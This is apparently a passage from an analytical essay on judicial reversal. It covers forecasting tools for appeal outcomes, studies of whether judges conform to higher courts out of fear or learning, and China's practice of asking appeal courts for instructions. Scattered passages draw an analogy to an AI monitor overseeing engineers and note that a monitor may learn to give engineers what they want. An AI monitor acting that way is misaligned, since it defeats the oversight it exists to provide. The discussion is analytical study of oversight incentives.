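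If a tool is equally good at spotting reversals and affirmances, a coefficient of 0.35 means that it gets about 71% of each right. The experts' 0.13 corresponds to about 58%. The tool's overall accuracy of 71% would be lower than the 79% achieved by always guessing "affirmed", but it would be far more informative. Its warnings of reversal would be right about 39% of the time, so switching would still not be the safer choice. A tool that warned only in the clearest cases could do better.

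The experts' poor predictions may matter as much as the model's success. They had worked in federal courts for 11 years on average, yet they predicted the panels' decisions only slightly better than chance. This suggests that overseers who worry about reversal often can't tell which rulings are at risk, so they could learn something even from a mediocre tool. The comparison isn't quite fair to trial judges, though, since the experts hadn't heard the cases themselves.

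### Easier tests

Some higher scores come from tests that wouldn't help an overseer. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) reports an F1 of 81.5% for Indian appeals, but the system works from the appeal record, including the appeal court's own ruling, so it extracts the result from a decision that already exists.

Information can leak into a test in less obvious ways. *Predicting Brazilian Court Decisions* (2019) reports an F1 of 80.2% on 4,043 cases. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino criticize its random division of cases into training and test sets, because a model can then learn from later decisions how the court was ruling when a test case was decided. They trained their own models on appeals up to March 2018 and tested them on the following two years. Accuracy didn't decline over those years, but the panels had decided all these cases before the models were published, so the forecasts couldn't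 have changed the verdicts.

Finding a mistake can also be much easier than predicting a reversal. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into Chinese criminal judgments, such as a prison term above the legal maximum. The best models judged whether a ruling contained an error with 92% accuracy. Real reversals often depend on disputed evidence, and the appeal court may simply disagree with the lower court. This is a reason to expect good forecasts when an engineer applies a fixed rule, such as "no passwords outside the internal network", and worse ones when the engineer has to decide whether a file is sensitive.

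### The Supreme Court

Researchers have tried to predict the US Supreme Court's decisions for decades. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes a contest to predict the outcomes of cases in the term that began in 2002. A simple algorithm that used six facts about each case, such as the type of party and the court the case came from, predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, while legal experts' individual predictions were right 59% of the time. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) later built a model that covered decisions from 1816 to 2015 and predicted about 70% of case outcomes correctly.

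The Supreme Court chooses its cases and tends to pick rulings that it thinks may be wrong, so a forecaster who always guesses "reversed" will usually be right. In the 2024 term that guess was right in 41 of 56 cases, or 73%. Stiglitz applied the model by Katz and colleagues to the same term, using only facts known by the time of oral argument, and the model was also right 73% of the time.

Stiglitz's own model did better. After training on the 2010 to 2023 terms, it predicted 46 of the 56 cases correctly, or 82%, against 76% for a website that pools people's predictions. Always guessing "reversed" would have been right in 41 cases, only five fewer than the model. The model correctly predicted 39 of the 41 reversals but only 7 of the 15 affirmances.

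A lower court couldn't have made these forecasts before it ruled, because the model uses the Supreme Court briefs and oral argument. The 82% also applies only to cases the Court has agreed to hear. A federal appeals judge who wants to know the chance of reversal must first estimate the chance of review, which is usually tiny.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5 and three other general-purpose models on every case argued in the 2025 term. They conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' skill, because much of their accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological divisions. The models also predicted too many such divisions, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

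### Which cases the forecast gets right

An overseer deciding whether to follow a forecast needs to know how likely it is to be right in that case. A forecast is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% chance of reversal end in reversal. Stiglitz's model was fairly well calibrated on the justices' votes, with its probabilities off by about six percentage points on average.

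A perfectly calibrated tool can also fail to distinguish safe rulings from risky ones. Suppose a court reverses 10 of 100 rulings. One tool gives every ruling a 10% risk of reversal. Another gives 80 of them a 2.5% risk and the other 20 a 40% risk, and the court reverses two of the 80 and eight of the 20. Both tools are perfectly calibrated, but only the second identifies which rulings are riskier.

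The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, measures this difference. Lower scores are better. These two tools score 0.09 and about 0.07. Stiglitz's model scored 0.16 on cases, while giving every case the same 73% chance of reversal would have scored about 0.20.

In the two-outcome model, a forecast's errors are random, but real errors probably cluster in the hard cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 uploads are obvious and the forecast is always right about them, but it is right only half the time on the other 100. Its accuracy is 95%, but the monitor doesn't need a forecast for the obvious uploads, and the forecast is useless for the rest, where the monitor and the engineer are likely to disagree. A forecast's value to an overseer depends on how often it is right when it contradicts the overseer's own reading.

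Controversial cases can be easier to predict than unanimous ones. Stiglitz's model was right about 90% of the decisions issued in June, when the Court tends to release its most divisive rulings, because the justices split along familiar lines in many of them. But it correctly predicted only one of the six cases in which the justices unanimously upheld the lower court. Stiglitz thinks it defaulted to "reversed" when it had little other information.

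### Forecasting the people who review AI

AI developers routinely build models that predict reviewers' verdicts. A *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. AI judges, models that grade work according to written instructions, often stand in for human reviewers.

Yang and colleagues used an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, to grade the appeal judgments that their systems drafted. Four legal experts graded 50 of the same cases, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's. That is encouraging, but a correlation measures only how closely the scores rise and fall together, not how often the model and an expert would agree on whether to pass or reject a draft.

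A capable AI judge can still be poor at forecasting what human judges will decide. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that professional judges and students had also taken. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of the model and the students, but sympathy did not. The pattern was reversed for the professional judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like a human judge, but none worked. GPT-4o is now an old model, but asking a model for the right decision is still different from asking it what a particular reviewer will decide.

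A reviewer's inconsistency limits how accurately anyone can forecast the verdict. Suppose an engineer reviewing a file would reach one verdict 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, depending on mood or how busy the day is. A forecast based only on the file could be right at most 90% of the time, and two separate reviews by that engineer would agree only 82% of the time.

An AI reviewer may be much easier to predict. If the overseer can run the same model with the same instructions and file, it can get the verdict in advance, apart from any randomness in the model's output. The forecast would then be close to perfect, and in the two-outcome model, conformity takes the least fear of reversal when forecasts are that accurate.

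### A French ban

Article 33 of France's justice reform law of March 2019 forbids reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The law still allows forecasts based on the facts of a case and the relevant rules, so it mainly restricts forecasts based on a particular judge's leanings. If Stillwell and Harrington are right about where much of the models' accuracy comes from, a similar ban in the United States would make forecasts of individual justices noticeably less accurate.

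Courts can also make themselves harder to predict without punishing anyone. Stiglitz suggests that they could publish unsigned opinions, suppress dissents, or wait longer before announcing which judges will hear a case. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., by contrast, now names its panels earlier to make its decisions easier to predict.

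## How judges respond to the risk and the experience of reversal

A federal trial judge in the United States doesn't know which three appeal judges might review a ruling because, as Boyd and Spriggs point out, the court assigns the panel only after the losing side appeals. The judge does know the *circuit*, the regional appeal court whose members make up the panel, and has a rough idea of their politics. This is useful because, as Cohen and Dehejia (2024) find in *Judges Judging Judges*, the chance of reversal depends partly on the political parties of the panel and the trial judge, most strongly in ideological cases.

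The judges in the studies below had only this general sense of their reviewers, and no forecast of how those reviewers would rule on a particular case. The studies can still show whether judges shift their decisions towards their reviewers' views, and whether they do so because they fear reversal.

### Does agreement rise with the chance of review?

When researchers ask judges about reversal, they tend to say they don't care much about it. Klein and Hume cite a survey in which appeals judges said this and ranked the Supreme Court's likely response low among their influences. District judges gave similar answers about the courts of appeals. Judges might say this whether or not it was true, so their rulings are better evidence.

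To test whether agreement rises with the chance of review, as it should if judges fear reversal, Klein and Hume first worked out what makes the Supreme Court take a case, using only things the appeals judges could have known when they ruled. Four things mattered:

- whether the trial judge had published an opinion;
- whether circuits disagreed about a legal issue in the case;
- whether the circuit had heard the case *en banc*, with all or most of its judges instead of the usual three;
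- how many other appeals were competing for the Court's attention that year.

For each of their 450 search-and-seizure cases they then estimated the chance of review if the appeals court ruled against the Supreme Court's likely view. The average was 27%, far above the Court's overall review rate, partly because a ruling that the Court dislikes is more likely to get its attention. Grouping their raw counts into wider bands gives this pattern:

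| Estimated chance of review | Cases | Appeals court ruled as the Supreme Court probably would |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 52 | 96% |
| 10–30% | 301 | 79% |
| 30–50% | 21 | 71% |
| 50–70% | 57 | 68% |
| Above 70% | 19 | 63% |

Appeals courts agreed with the Supreme Court less often as the chance of review rose. After adjusting for the judges' ideology and for how predictable the Supreme Court was in each case, Klein and Hume found that raising the chance of review from 10% to 50% lowered the probability of agreement by six percentage points, with a standard error of three. Judges who feared reversal would have agreed more often as review became more likely, so Klein and Hume conclude that this fear can't explain why appeals courts agree with the Supreme Court so often.

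This inference is doubtful because cases likely to attract review are also unusual. A circuit usually hears a case en banc because the question is important or its own judges disagree about it. Suppose that judges who did not fear reversal would match the Supreme Court in 82% of routine cases and 58% of hard ones, and that fear adds ten points in the hard cases because those are the ones the Court reviews. Agreement would still be lower in the hard cases, at 68% compared with 82%, and these rates alone would not reveal the effect of fear. Agreement was in fact about 23 points lower in cases heard en banc and about 9 points lower in cases involving a conflict between circuits, the two strongest signs that the Court would take a case.

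Klein and Hume anticipated this objection and reply that a legal question may be unsettled only because nobody has raised it before, and that the Supreme Court's decision may still be easy to guess. A statistical model that used a handful of facts about each search accounted for about three-quarters of the Court's decisions. Judges also have more to fear in unsettled cases, because a reversal there can create a national precedent they dislike. And a judge can sometimes rule as she likes on the disputed legal question while using another issue to reach the result the Supreme Court would want.

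These are reasonable replies, but they don't rule out a moderate amount of fear. Caseload offers a cleaner test, because it changes the chance of review without changing the case. The circuits decided 2,681 cases in 1961 and 19,322 in 1990, while the Supreme Court's capacity did not grow nearly as fast, so a judge in 1990 had much less reason to worry about reversal. Yet Klein and Hume estimate that agreement in the average case was only one or two points lower. The standard error was about six points, though, so the true change could have been a drop of more than ten points or a rise of nearly as much.

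They wanted to explain why agreement is so common, not to show that judges don't fear reversal, and they strongly suspect that fear changes some decisions. They draw a comparison with crime. If extra police reduce drug dealing in a neighbourhood, fear of punishment clearly has some effect, but it doesn't follow that fear keeps most people from burglary or fraud. A later finding that judges respond to the risk of reversal therefore need not contradict them.

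One of their own results hints at such a response. Circuits that the Supreme Court had recently reversed disproportionately often agreed with it slightly more, with a difference of about four percentage points between a circuit near the bottom of the range of past reversals and one near the top. Those reversals didn't make the Court noticeably more likely to review the circuit's next case, so a judge who was calculating risks had little reason to react to them. The result fits better with judges having learned from being reversed.

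### Trial judges and the circuit above them

Klein and Hume suspected that trial judges would take reversal more seriously than appeals judges do, because higher courts review much more of their work. According to Boyd and Spriggs, the federal district courts closed more than 350,000 cases in 2006. The courts of appeals handle about 50,000 cases a year, which is roughly one appeal for every seven closed cases, and many of the closed cases had settled. In the two-outcome model, with *p* at 0.8, *q* at 0.7 and a perfect forecast, a judge who faces review one time in seven conforms if she dislikes reversal about 1.8 times as much as she values being right, compared with 130 times for appeals judges under the Supreme Court.

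Olson and Rivero (2022), in *Appellate Court Influence over District Courts in the United States*, found that trial judges follow the circuit court above them. They studied 99,188 votes by district judges in politicized areas of law. They compared each judge's votes across years, as retirements and appointments changed the circuit, and subtracted whatever changed for all judges in a given year. The result therefore can't come just from liberal judges having always sat under liberal circuits.

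District judges cast more liberal votes as the circuit above them became more liberal. A one-unit rise in Olson and Rivero's index of circuit liberalism was associated with an increase of about six percentage points in the chance of a liberal vote. The index seems to be based on the ideology scores of the presidents who appointed the circuit's judges. Those scores run from −1 to 1, so few circuits can have moved close to a full unit, and the actual change in the chance of a liberal vote was probably a few percentage points at most.

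The response was larger where appeals were more common. In one of the main versions of the analysis, covering the years after 1970, a one-unit shift in the circuit changed the chance of a liberal vote by about 5 percentage points where there was one appeal for every ten cases closed, and by about 11 where there were two. Districts with more reversals showed the same pattern. These results are less solid than the basic one. The link with the appeal rate is only borderline with the strictest controls and disappears with no controls.

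Olson and Rivero also looked for a motive. District judges have the best chance of promotion when a president of their own party is in office, but judges in that position responded no more than others. Newer judges, who have more of their careers ahead of them, also responded no more than others. Judges with heavy workloads, who should be keenest to avoid having a case sent back, were no more responsive than judges with light ones.

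*The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (2026) reports that judges with lower reversal rates are more likely to be promoted. Presidents may dislike reversals themselves, or they may prefer better judges, who make fewer mistakes and so are reversed less often. Courts assign appeal panels at random, and some panels are harsher than others, so two equally good judges can end up with different reversal rates through luck. Presidents don't appear to punish the unlucky judge, but luck explains too little of the variation in reversal rates for this test to be conclusive. If presidents do disregard luck, an ambitious judge should concentrate on avoiding mistakes, and has little to gain from guessing what a particular panel would like.

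District judges may follow the circuit because they dislike being overturned, or because its rulings bind them. A circuit that becomes more conservative issues more conservative rulings, and one that hears more appeals issues more binding rulings, so frequent review raises both the risk of reversal and the amount of guidance. Olson and Rivero's evidence shows that trial judges respond to their reviewers, which is more than Klein and Hume found for appeals judges, but it does not establish whether fear of reversal is the cause.

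Boyd and Spriggs had earlier found no evidence that district judges anticipate review. They counted how often the district courts in each circuit cited, followed or criticized 2,274 Supreme Court precedents from the 1969 to 1985 terms in each year up to 2005, which gave them 722,410 observations. District courts were less likely to follow a precedent that was further from their own ideology. If they were also anticipating review, this reluctance should have weakened when the circuit above them was closer to the precedent than they were. The estimate for following a precedent was slightly in that direction but well within the range of chance, and the estimate for ordinary citations was in the opposite direction.

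The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Boyd and Spriggs treated all the district courts in a circuit as a single court, which hides differences between judges, and they measured each circuit by its median member. When Olson and Rivero used the median instead of the average, they also found no effect. The average is arguably the better measure for a trial judge who doesn't know who will be on the panel. Replacing a moderately liberal judge with a very liberal one may leave the circuit's median unchanged, but it makes some of the possible panels more liberal. Still, Olson and Rivero's result deserves some caution because it depends on the choice between two sensible measures.

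Subject matter also makes a large difference. In Olson and Rivero's data, a one-unit shift in the circuit changed the chance of a liberal vote by about 14 percentage points in civil rights and civil liberties cases and about 3 points in economic cases. Criminal cases showed no reliable response. Disputes over police searches mostly arise in criminal cases, so Klein and Hume were looking for fear of reversal in an area where even trial judges, who face much more review, show little sign of it.

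### When the sample contains only appeals

Studying only the cases that somebody appealed can hide anticipation, or even make it look like defiance. Take a liberal judge with 100 cases in which she would personally prefer the liberal side. Under a liberal circuit she rules for that side in 80 of them. Under a conservative circuit she expects reversals and does so in only 60. Now suppose that the losers appeal half of the rulings that the circuit would dislike and a tenth of those that it would like:

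| | Liberal circuit | Conservative circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rulings | 80 | 60 |
| Conservative rulings | 20 | 40 |
| Appeals against liberal rulings | 8 | 30 |
| Appeals against conservative rulings | 10 | 4 |
| Liberal share of all rulings | 80% | 60% |
| Liberal share of appealed rulings | 44% | 88% |

A conservative circuit makes this judge less liberal, but the cases in which she deferred to the circuit's views rarely reach the appeal court. A researcher who saw only the appeals would therefore conclude that a conservative circuit makes her twice as liberal.

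Randazzo (2008), in *Strategic Anticipation and the Hierarchy of Justice in U.S. District Courts*, used a sample of this kind, made up of district court cases from 1925 to 1996 that the courts of appeals later reviewed. Standard statistical methods showed no sign that the trial judges anticipated how the appeal court would respond. He then modeled each ruling as a strategic choice made with that response in mind. In this model, a judge's ideology had about half as much influence on the ruling when the judge expected a hostile response. The effect appeared in civil liberties and economic cases but not in criminal ones, the same division that Olson and Rivero later found.

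Halving the influence of ideology is a big effect, and the example above shows why ordinary methods might miss it. But the finding depends heavily on the strategic model being right, since the effect appears in the data only when that model is used. No model can fully replace the cases that nobody appealed, some of which may have gone unappealed because the judge had given the appeal court what it wanted. Olson and Rivero's study is more convincing on this point because they analysed trial judges' votes whether or not anyone appealed, and they found a response with simpler methods.

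The same thing could happen with the monitor and the engineer. If a company keeps records only of disputed decisions, those records will include few decisions by a monitor that has learned to give engineers what they want.

### Precedents that the sitting Court dislikes

Anticipation should be easiest to see when a higher court's present leanings differ from its past rulings. *Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Westerland, Segal and colleagues, 2010) tracks how the courts of appeals treated a random sample of 500 Supreme Court decisions from the 1953 to 1990 terms, following them up to 2000. In the 10,198 responses analysed, the courts complied with the precedent about half the time and deviated from it 29% of the time, usually by declaring that it didn't apply to the case. The remaining responses were neutral.

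Appeals courts' compliance with Supreme Court precedent depended on who sat on the Supreme Court at the time. When the current justices were ideologically close to those who had set the precedent, a court of appeals treated it favourably 54% of the time and deviated from it 25% of the time. When they were far apart, favourable treatment fell to 41% and deviation rose to 37%. The appeals judges' own ideological distance from the precedent made no measurable difference once Westerland and colleagues accounted for the change in the Supreme Court. They take this as a sign that the Court controls lower-court judges effectively, even though it hears and reverses well under 1% of their cases.

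This is probably the best evidence that appeals judges pay attention to the current justices as well as to the precedents, but it's weaker evidence that they fear the justices. Justices who dislike an old precedent will tend to decide related cases the other way, and lower courts have to apply those decisions too. Westerland and colleagues adjusted for how often the Supreme Court had endorsed or criticized the precedent itself, but a new ruling can weaken an old one without mentioning it.

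The courts of appeals also followed their own past decisions, which the theory of control from above had not predicted. If a circuit had never treated a precedent favourably, it did so 43% of the time. This rose to 64% after ten favourable treatments and to over 91% after 30. Judges who cared only about how the current justices would react would have no reason to consider their own court's past decisions. The pattern looks more like ordinary respect for precedent, or perhaps a busy court reusing its earlier work.

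Westerland and colleagues use the *Dickerson* case to illustrate conformity to the sitting Supreme Court. In 1999 the Fourth Circuit held that it didn't have to follow *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 ruling that requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them. The justices of 1999 were far more conservative than those of 1966. If the Fourth Circuit was trying to conform to their views, it predicted their decision wrongly, despite having a good idea of their leanings. The Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit the following year, by seven votes to two, and kept *Miranda*.

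The full circuit can also review an appeals panel's decision by rehearing the case en banc. The panel's judges work with the circuit's other judges and know their views well. Hinkle (2016), in *Strategic Anticipation of En Banc Review in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, studied how panels used their circuit's earlier search-and-seizure decisions, starting from a collection of 13,334 published opinions. A panel was less likely to criticize or narrow a precedent if the full circuit was ideologically closer to that precedent. The panel's own ideology helped predict whether it would cite a precedent, but only when the full circuit was well disposed towards that precedent.

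These effects were very small, which makes sense because en banc review is so rare. Hinkle argues that a judge gives up a lot by changing a vote to avoid an unlikely reversal, but almost nothing by softening the treatment of one precedent. That may help explain why Klein and Hume found no sign that fear of reversal affected the outcomes of search-and-seizure cases. A judge can make a concession in the opinion and still decide the case as she thinks right. But the concession can do harm, because later judges will rely on the opinion.

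### After a reversal

Judges who are often reversed may also differ from other judges in other ways, so comparing the two groups can't show how a reversal affects a judge. Bhuller and Sigstad (2025), in *Feedback and Learning*, avoid this problem by using Norway's random assignment of criminal cases, first to trial judges and then, on appeal, to panels. Some panels reverse more often than others, so two trial judges can pass similar sentences and fare differently on appeal because one drew a panel that reverses more often.

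Reversals made trial judges more or less likely to send later defendants to prison, depending on the direction of the reversal. For instance, after an appeal court replaced a prison sentence with something milder, the trial judge would use prison less. The later cases involved different defendants, so the judges were applying a general lesson from the reversal.

That lesson could be about the law or about staying out of trouble. To tell these apart, Bhuller and Sigstad compare the judges' behaviour with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a belief on new evidence. Suppose a judge wonders whether the appeal court considers prison too harsh for a certain kind of fraud. If it does, its panels reverse 60% of such prison sentences, and if it doesn't, they reverse 20%. A new judge who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should, after one reversal, be 75% sure that the court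 considers prison too harsh:

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

An experienced judge who had put the chance at 5% should raise it to about 14%. The same reversal raises the new judge's estimate by 25 points and the experienced judge's by 9. Neither estimate would change if panels reversed such sentences equally often regardless of what the court thought of prison for fraud.

Bhuller and Sigstad found that judges reacted more to a reversal when their prior beliefs were weaker and when the reversal carried more information. Fear of punishment alone doesn't obviously predict either pattern, because a reversal should hurt a confident judge at least as much as an uncertain one. This is the clearest evidence from any court that judges treat reversals as information.

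The judges' later sentences also moved further than Bayes' rule would justify, as if the new judge in the example had become 90% sure after a single reversal. Part of the excess could be reversal aversion on top of learning. It could also come from the habit of giving too much weight to recent, unpleasant events, and we can't distinguish the two from the random assignment of panels alone. Either way, the overreaction makes sentencing less accurate, because a judge who happens to draw an unusually harsh panel will give too much weight to that panel's opinion and sentence later defendants differently.

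Selection affects this study as well, though less seriously. *Den norske ankeprøvning ("siling") i straffesager set fra Danmark* (Garde, 2008) describes how three Norwegian appeal judges could refuse an oral hearing in any criminal case except a jury trial, and reports that the courts disposed of more than 60% of appeals this way. Full hearings, where many reversals presumably happen, went to cases that had passed this screening. Trial judges might reasonably learn more from a reversal under such a system than from one by a court that gives every appeal a full hearing.

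### Fear and learning

The Norwegian result seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that American district judges followed a new higher-court ruling in their pending cases but didn't react measurably to reversals. Chen and colleagues also relied on random assignment, in this case of the federal judges who set local precedent. The effect of a new ruling held when it was in the same area of law as the pending case and when the higher court had decided on the merits.

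The two studies probably measure different things. In Chen and colleagues' cases, a district judge with a pending case can read the circuit's recent decision in another judge's case. She can learn the same rule from the written ruling whether the circuit upheld or reversed her colleague. In Norway, the judge's own sentence was reversed. Sentencing also leaves a lot to discretion, and there may be no written rule for exactly when prison becomes too harsh, so a judge may have to exceed the limit to find it. In that situation, most of the information comes from the reversal itself.

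Reversals may also have had some effect in the American cases that the study couldn't detect. But a relevant ruling moved judges by about 30 points, whereas a much greater chance of review, in Klein and Hume's cases, didn't move them towards the Supreme Court at all. Judges follow higher courts mostly because those courts tell them what the law is.

In an earlier study of regulatory cases, Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller gave up fear of reversal as the explanation for a pattern that had seemed to fit it. Klein and Hume describe how the two researchers looked at appeals court decisions from 1991 to 1995 on whether to accept a government agency's reading of a law, which a Supreme Court ruling had told judges to do in most cases. Judges were more willing to accept a reading they disliked politically if a colleague on the panel had opposite leanings. Fear of reversal could explain this, because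 that colleague could write a dissent and alert the Supreme Court. But the Court was conservative in those years, so liberal judges should have been more afraid of it than conservative ones, and Cross and Tiller found the reverse.

Separating fear from learning requires a change that affects one and leaves the other alone:

| Change | What fear of reversal predicts | What learning predicts |
|---|---|---|
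| The chance of review rises, but the higher court issues no new rulings | More agreement | No change |
| New judges join the higher court but have not yet decided anything | A shift towards the new judges | Little change until they rule |
| A reversal tells the judge nothing new | More caution in later cases | No change |

Klein and Hume's caseload test comes closest to the first row, but it was too imprecise to settle much. Olson and Rivero's data might suit the second row. A judge who fears reversal can see that the circuit has moved as soon as the president's nominee takes office, while a judge who merely follows the circuit's rulings has no new ones to follow until the nominee has taken part in some. If district judges shifted their votes in those first months, the case that they fear reversal would be much stronger. The Norwegian overreaction is only loosely relevant to the third row,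 because those reversals did give the judges some information.

Differences between courts explain some of what remains. Appeals judges face only a remote risk of reversal by the Supreme Court, and such a reversal may not be much of a disgrace. *Understanding Judicial Hierarchy* notes that courts that choose their own cases often reverse to make a broader statement of policy, so a reversal needn't mean that the lower court made a mistake. The losing side at trial can usually appeal by right, and the appeals court is then more likely to be correcting an ordinary error. Both *r* and *R* are therefore probably higher for trial judges, which fits the stronger response that Olson and Rivero found.

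The politics of a case matters because it affects how well a judge can predict the appeal court's decision. Knowing that a circuit has become more conservative helps a judge guess how it will rule on a civil rights claim, but helps very little with a breach of contract dispute, where even a judge who strongly feared reversal would not know how to avoid it. Weak results in less political cases could therefore mean that judges don't fear reversal, or only that they can't tell what the appeal court wants.

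### What an accurate forecast could change

The two-outcome model shows how much this ignorance may matter. Suppose that appeals judges in Klein and Hume's cases could predict the Supreme Court's decisions roughly 75% of the time, about as well as the fact-based statistical model did. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.7, a judge then conforms only if *rR*/*A* is above 1.54. Even with a 50% chance of review, she would have to dislike reversal more than three times as much as she valued being right. With a 10% chance, she would have to dislike it more than 15 times as much.

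Few judges are likely to dislike reversal that strongly, so the model predicts roughly what Klein and Hume found, which was no visible rise in agreement between a 10% and a 50% chance of review. Their result is therefore compatible with judges disliking reversal quite a lot. But a judge who could predict her reviewers perfectly would conform at a 50% chance of review even if she disliked reversal only as much as she valued being right.

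These figures depend on invented values for *p* and *q*, and 75% may be too high, given how badly the Brazilian judges and clerks predicted appeals. A lower figure would strengthen the point. The modest effects in American courts come from judges who could rarely tell in advance which of their rulings a reviewer would overturn, so those effects are a poor guide to how the same judges would behave if they could tell. Sports officials under video review and Chinese trial judges who consult the appeal court come closer to being able to predict reversals.

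## Chinese courts that ask the appeal court before ruling

A Chinese judge can sometimes ask the appeal court how it would decide a pending case. This practice, called *qingshi* (请示), or "requesting instructions", comes much closer to a perfect forecast of the appeal court's verdict than anything the American or Norwegian judges had.

China has basic, intermediate and high courts, with the Supreme People's Court at the top. Most cases start in a basic court, and the loser can appeal to the court one level up. Suppose a basic-court judge is inclined to make a homeowner pay a builder but isn't sure the intermediate court would agree. China Justice Observer's *The Case-Instructing System in Chinese Courts* (2018), a summary of a 2005 article by the law professor Wan Yi, describes what can happen next:

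1. The basic court asks the intermediate court, orally or in writing, how to handle the case.
2. The intermediate court considers the question and replies. If it is unsure too, it can ask the court above it.
3. The basic court rules in line with the reply.
4. If the builder loses and appeals, the appeal usually goes to the same intermediate court.

The intermediate court's reply is accurate mainly because the court would have to contradict its own instructions to reverse the basic court, whereas a forecasting tool is accurate if it has learned how the reviewer tends to decide. The intermediate court has committed itself before the basic court rules against the builder.

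### What is left of the appeal

A 2005 article in the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily* criticized the practice. According to CECC's *Use of Advisory Opinions By the Judiciary Draws Media Fire* (2005), a note by a US government commission on China, the article objected that higher courts often decide without all the trial evidence, and that an appeal is nearly meaningless when the appeal court has in effect already ruled. Wan Yi likewise called the right of appeal illusory in these cases.

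An early reply from the appeal court can harm even the cases that are later appealed. In the two-outcome model, an overseer's conformity doesn't harm the cases that the reviewer examines, because the reviewer would have decided those anyway. Suppose, though, that an intermediate court is right 85% of the time after reading the whole file and hearing both sides' lawyers, but only 75% of the time when it answers another court's question. If it always stands by its replies, 100 more of every 1,000 appeals will end wrongly than if it had waited for the appeal. These numbers are invented, and a real court may change its mind when an appeal brings out something new, though it has to admit a mistake to do so.

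The best defence of qingshi is that the higher court often judges better. Wan Yi points out that judges in higher courts tend to be more professional, while most cases start in the lowest courts. New and difficult questions therefore first reach the judges least able to answer them, and the law has often not kept up with social change. The higher court's replies can also make the law more uniform.

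Like the proxy view of lower courts, this defence is stronger on questions of law than of fact. It justifies asking a better court for help, but not having that court hear the appeal against its own answer.

### Why judges ask

Nobody publishes figures on how many requests Chinese courts make. *Supreme People's Court Updates Its Request for Instructions Procedures*, a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, cites a very experienced Chinese judge as saying that one important reason lower-court judges ask is to avoid "making mistakes" that could have consequences for them or lead to a reversal.

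A reversal can count heavily against a Chinese judge. The legal scholar Carl Minzner documented that local courts were counting "incorrectly decided cases" in their annual performance targets by the 2000s. If a court treats reversals as evidence of such mistakes, a judge has a reason to ask the appeal court for instructions even when she is confident of her reading.

Fear of reversal would still have to be strong to change most rulings, because few cases are appealed. *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件* (Feng, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, gives an appeal rate of 2.88% for first-instance civil and commercial cases in 2025. With *p* at 0.8, *q* at 0.7 and a perfect forecast, a judge facing that rate conforms only if she dislikes reversal about nine times as much as she values being right. But judges probably ask the appeal court about cases they expect someone to appeal, and much less fear would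 be enough to change those rulings.

Judges also have political reasons to ask for instructions. According to CECC, officials from a powerful agency may press a judge to rule in their favour. If she gives in, higher courts may discipline her for ignoring the law, and if she refuses, she may anger the Party or the government. Asking for instructions passes the decision to someone else, so she might ask even if she did not fear reversal.

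Xin He, in *Black Hole of Responsibility* (2012), shows how a whole court can do the same thing. He read the 2009 minutes of the adjudication committee in a basic court in Shaanxi province. Such a committee consists mostly of the court's leaders and has the final say within the court on important cases. This one considered 430 cases in 46 meetings, spending roughly 20 minutes on each case, and often decided to seek instructions from higher courts. When members couldn't agree, the court's president would either seek instructions or send the judge back to investigate further. None of the members signed the minutes, and no individual was responsible for a decision. He concludes that the committee had become a way for judges and its own members to avoid responsibility.

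### The 2023 procedures

In June 2023 the Supreme People's Court issued new procedures, effective 1 September, for the requests that reach it. Courts can ask about questions of law but not questions of fact. They can ask when the law has no clear rule on a seriously disputed point, when judges disagree sharply about what a rule means, or when courts plainly decide similar cases differently. They can also ask when circumstances have changed so much that applying an old interpretation would be clearly unfair, and a catch-all category covers other major disputes.

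Normally only a high court can submit a request to the Supreme People's Court, so a basic court must pass its question up through the courts between them. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor, the requesting court's adjudication committee must already have considered the question. The request must include a search of earlier cases and the views of the judges who heard the current case. The Supreme People's Court's case-filing division then has three days to accept or reject it. If the division accepts it, judges discuss the question at a meeting, the research office checks their draft reply, and a vice-president approves it. The Supreme People's Court has two months to reply but can extend the deadline.

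The requesting court must follow the reply but may not cite it as the basis for its judgment, so the losing side may never learn where the decision came from. The Supreme People's Court publishes some other answers as formal judicial interpretations, which lawyers can read and argue about. Courts across the country must cite these interpretations when they rely on them.

The procedures exclude requests about questions of fact, which are the hardest to defend, and require a court to write down its own view first, which makes it harder to ask casually. But they don't solve the problem of early commitment, and they don't cover three groups of cases or any informal requests.

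The largest gap is probably the "four types of cases", which include politically sensitive cases, difficult ones and mass disputes. Court leaders can consult higher courts about these under separate guidance. Local definitions can be very broad. In 2018 the high court of Shandong province issued rules on reporting sensitive matters and requesting instructions about them, *关于进一步加强重大问题重大敏感案件重大敏感事项报告（请示）工作规定（试行）*. Under these rules, a case is sensitive if it might cause wide controversy or attract media attention. The rules also cover major public-interest cases and those touching on religion, ethnicity or national defence. The requests most likely to involve political pressure therefore fall largely outside the 2023 procedures.

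Certain major criminal cases are also exempt, as are reviews of arbitration awards. According to China Justice Observer, an intermediate court that wants to refuse to enforce a foreign award must first get the agreement of its high court and then of the Supreme People's Court, but it can enforce the award without their approval. Refusing is therefore much more work, so a busy judge may lean towards enforcement even without predicting what the higher courts would think.

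### A faster way to ask

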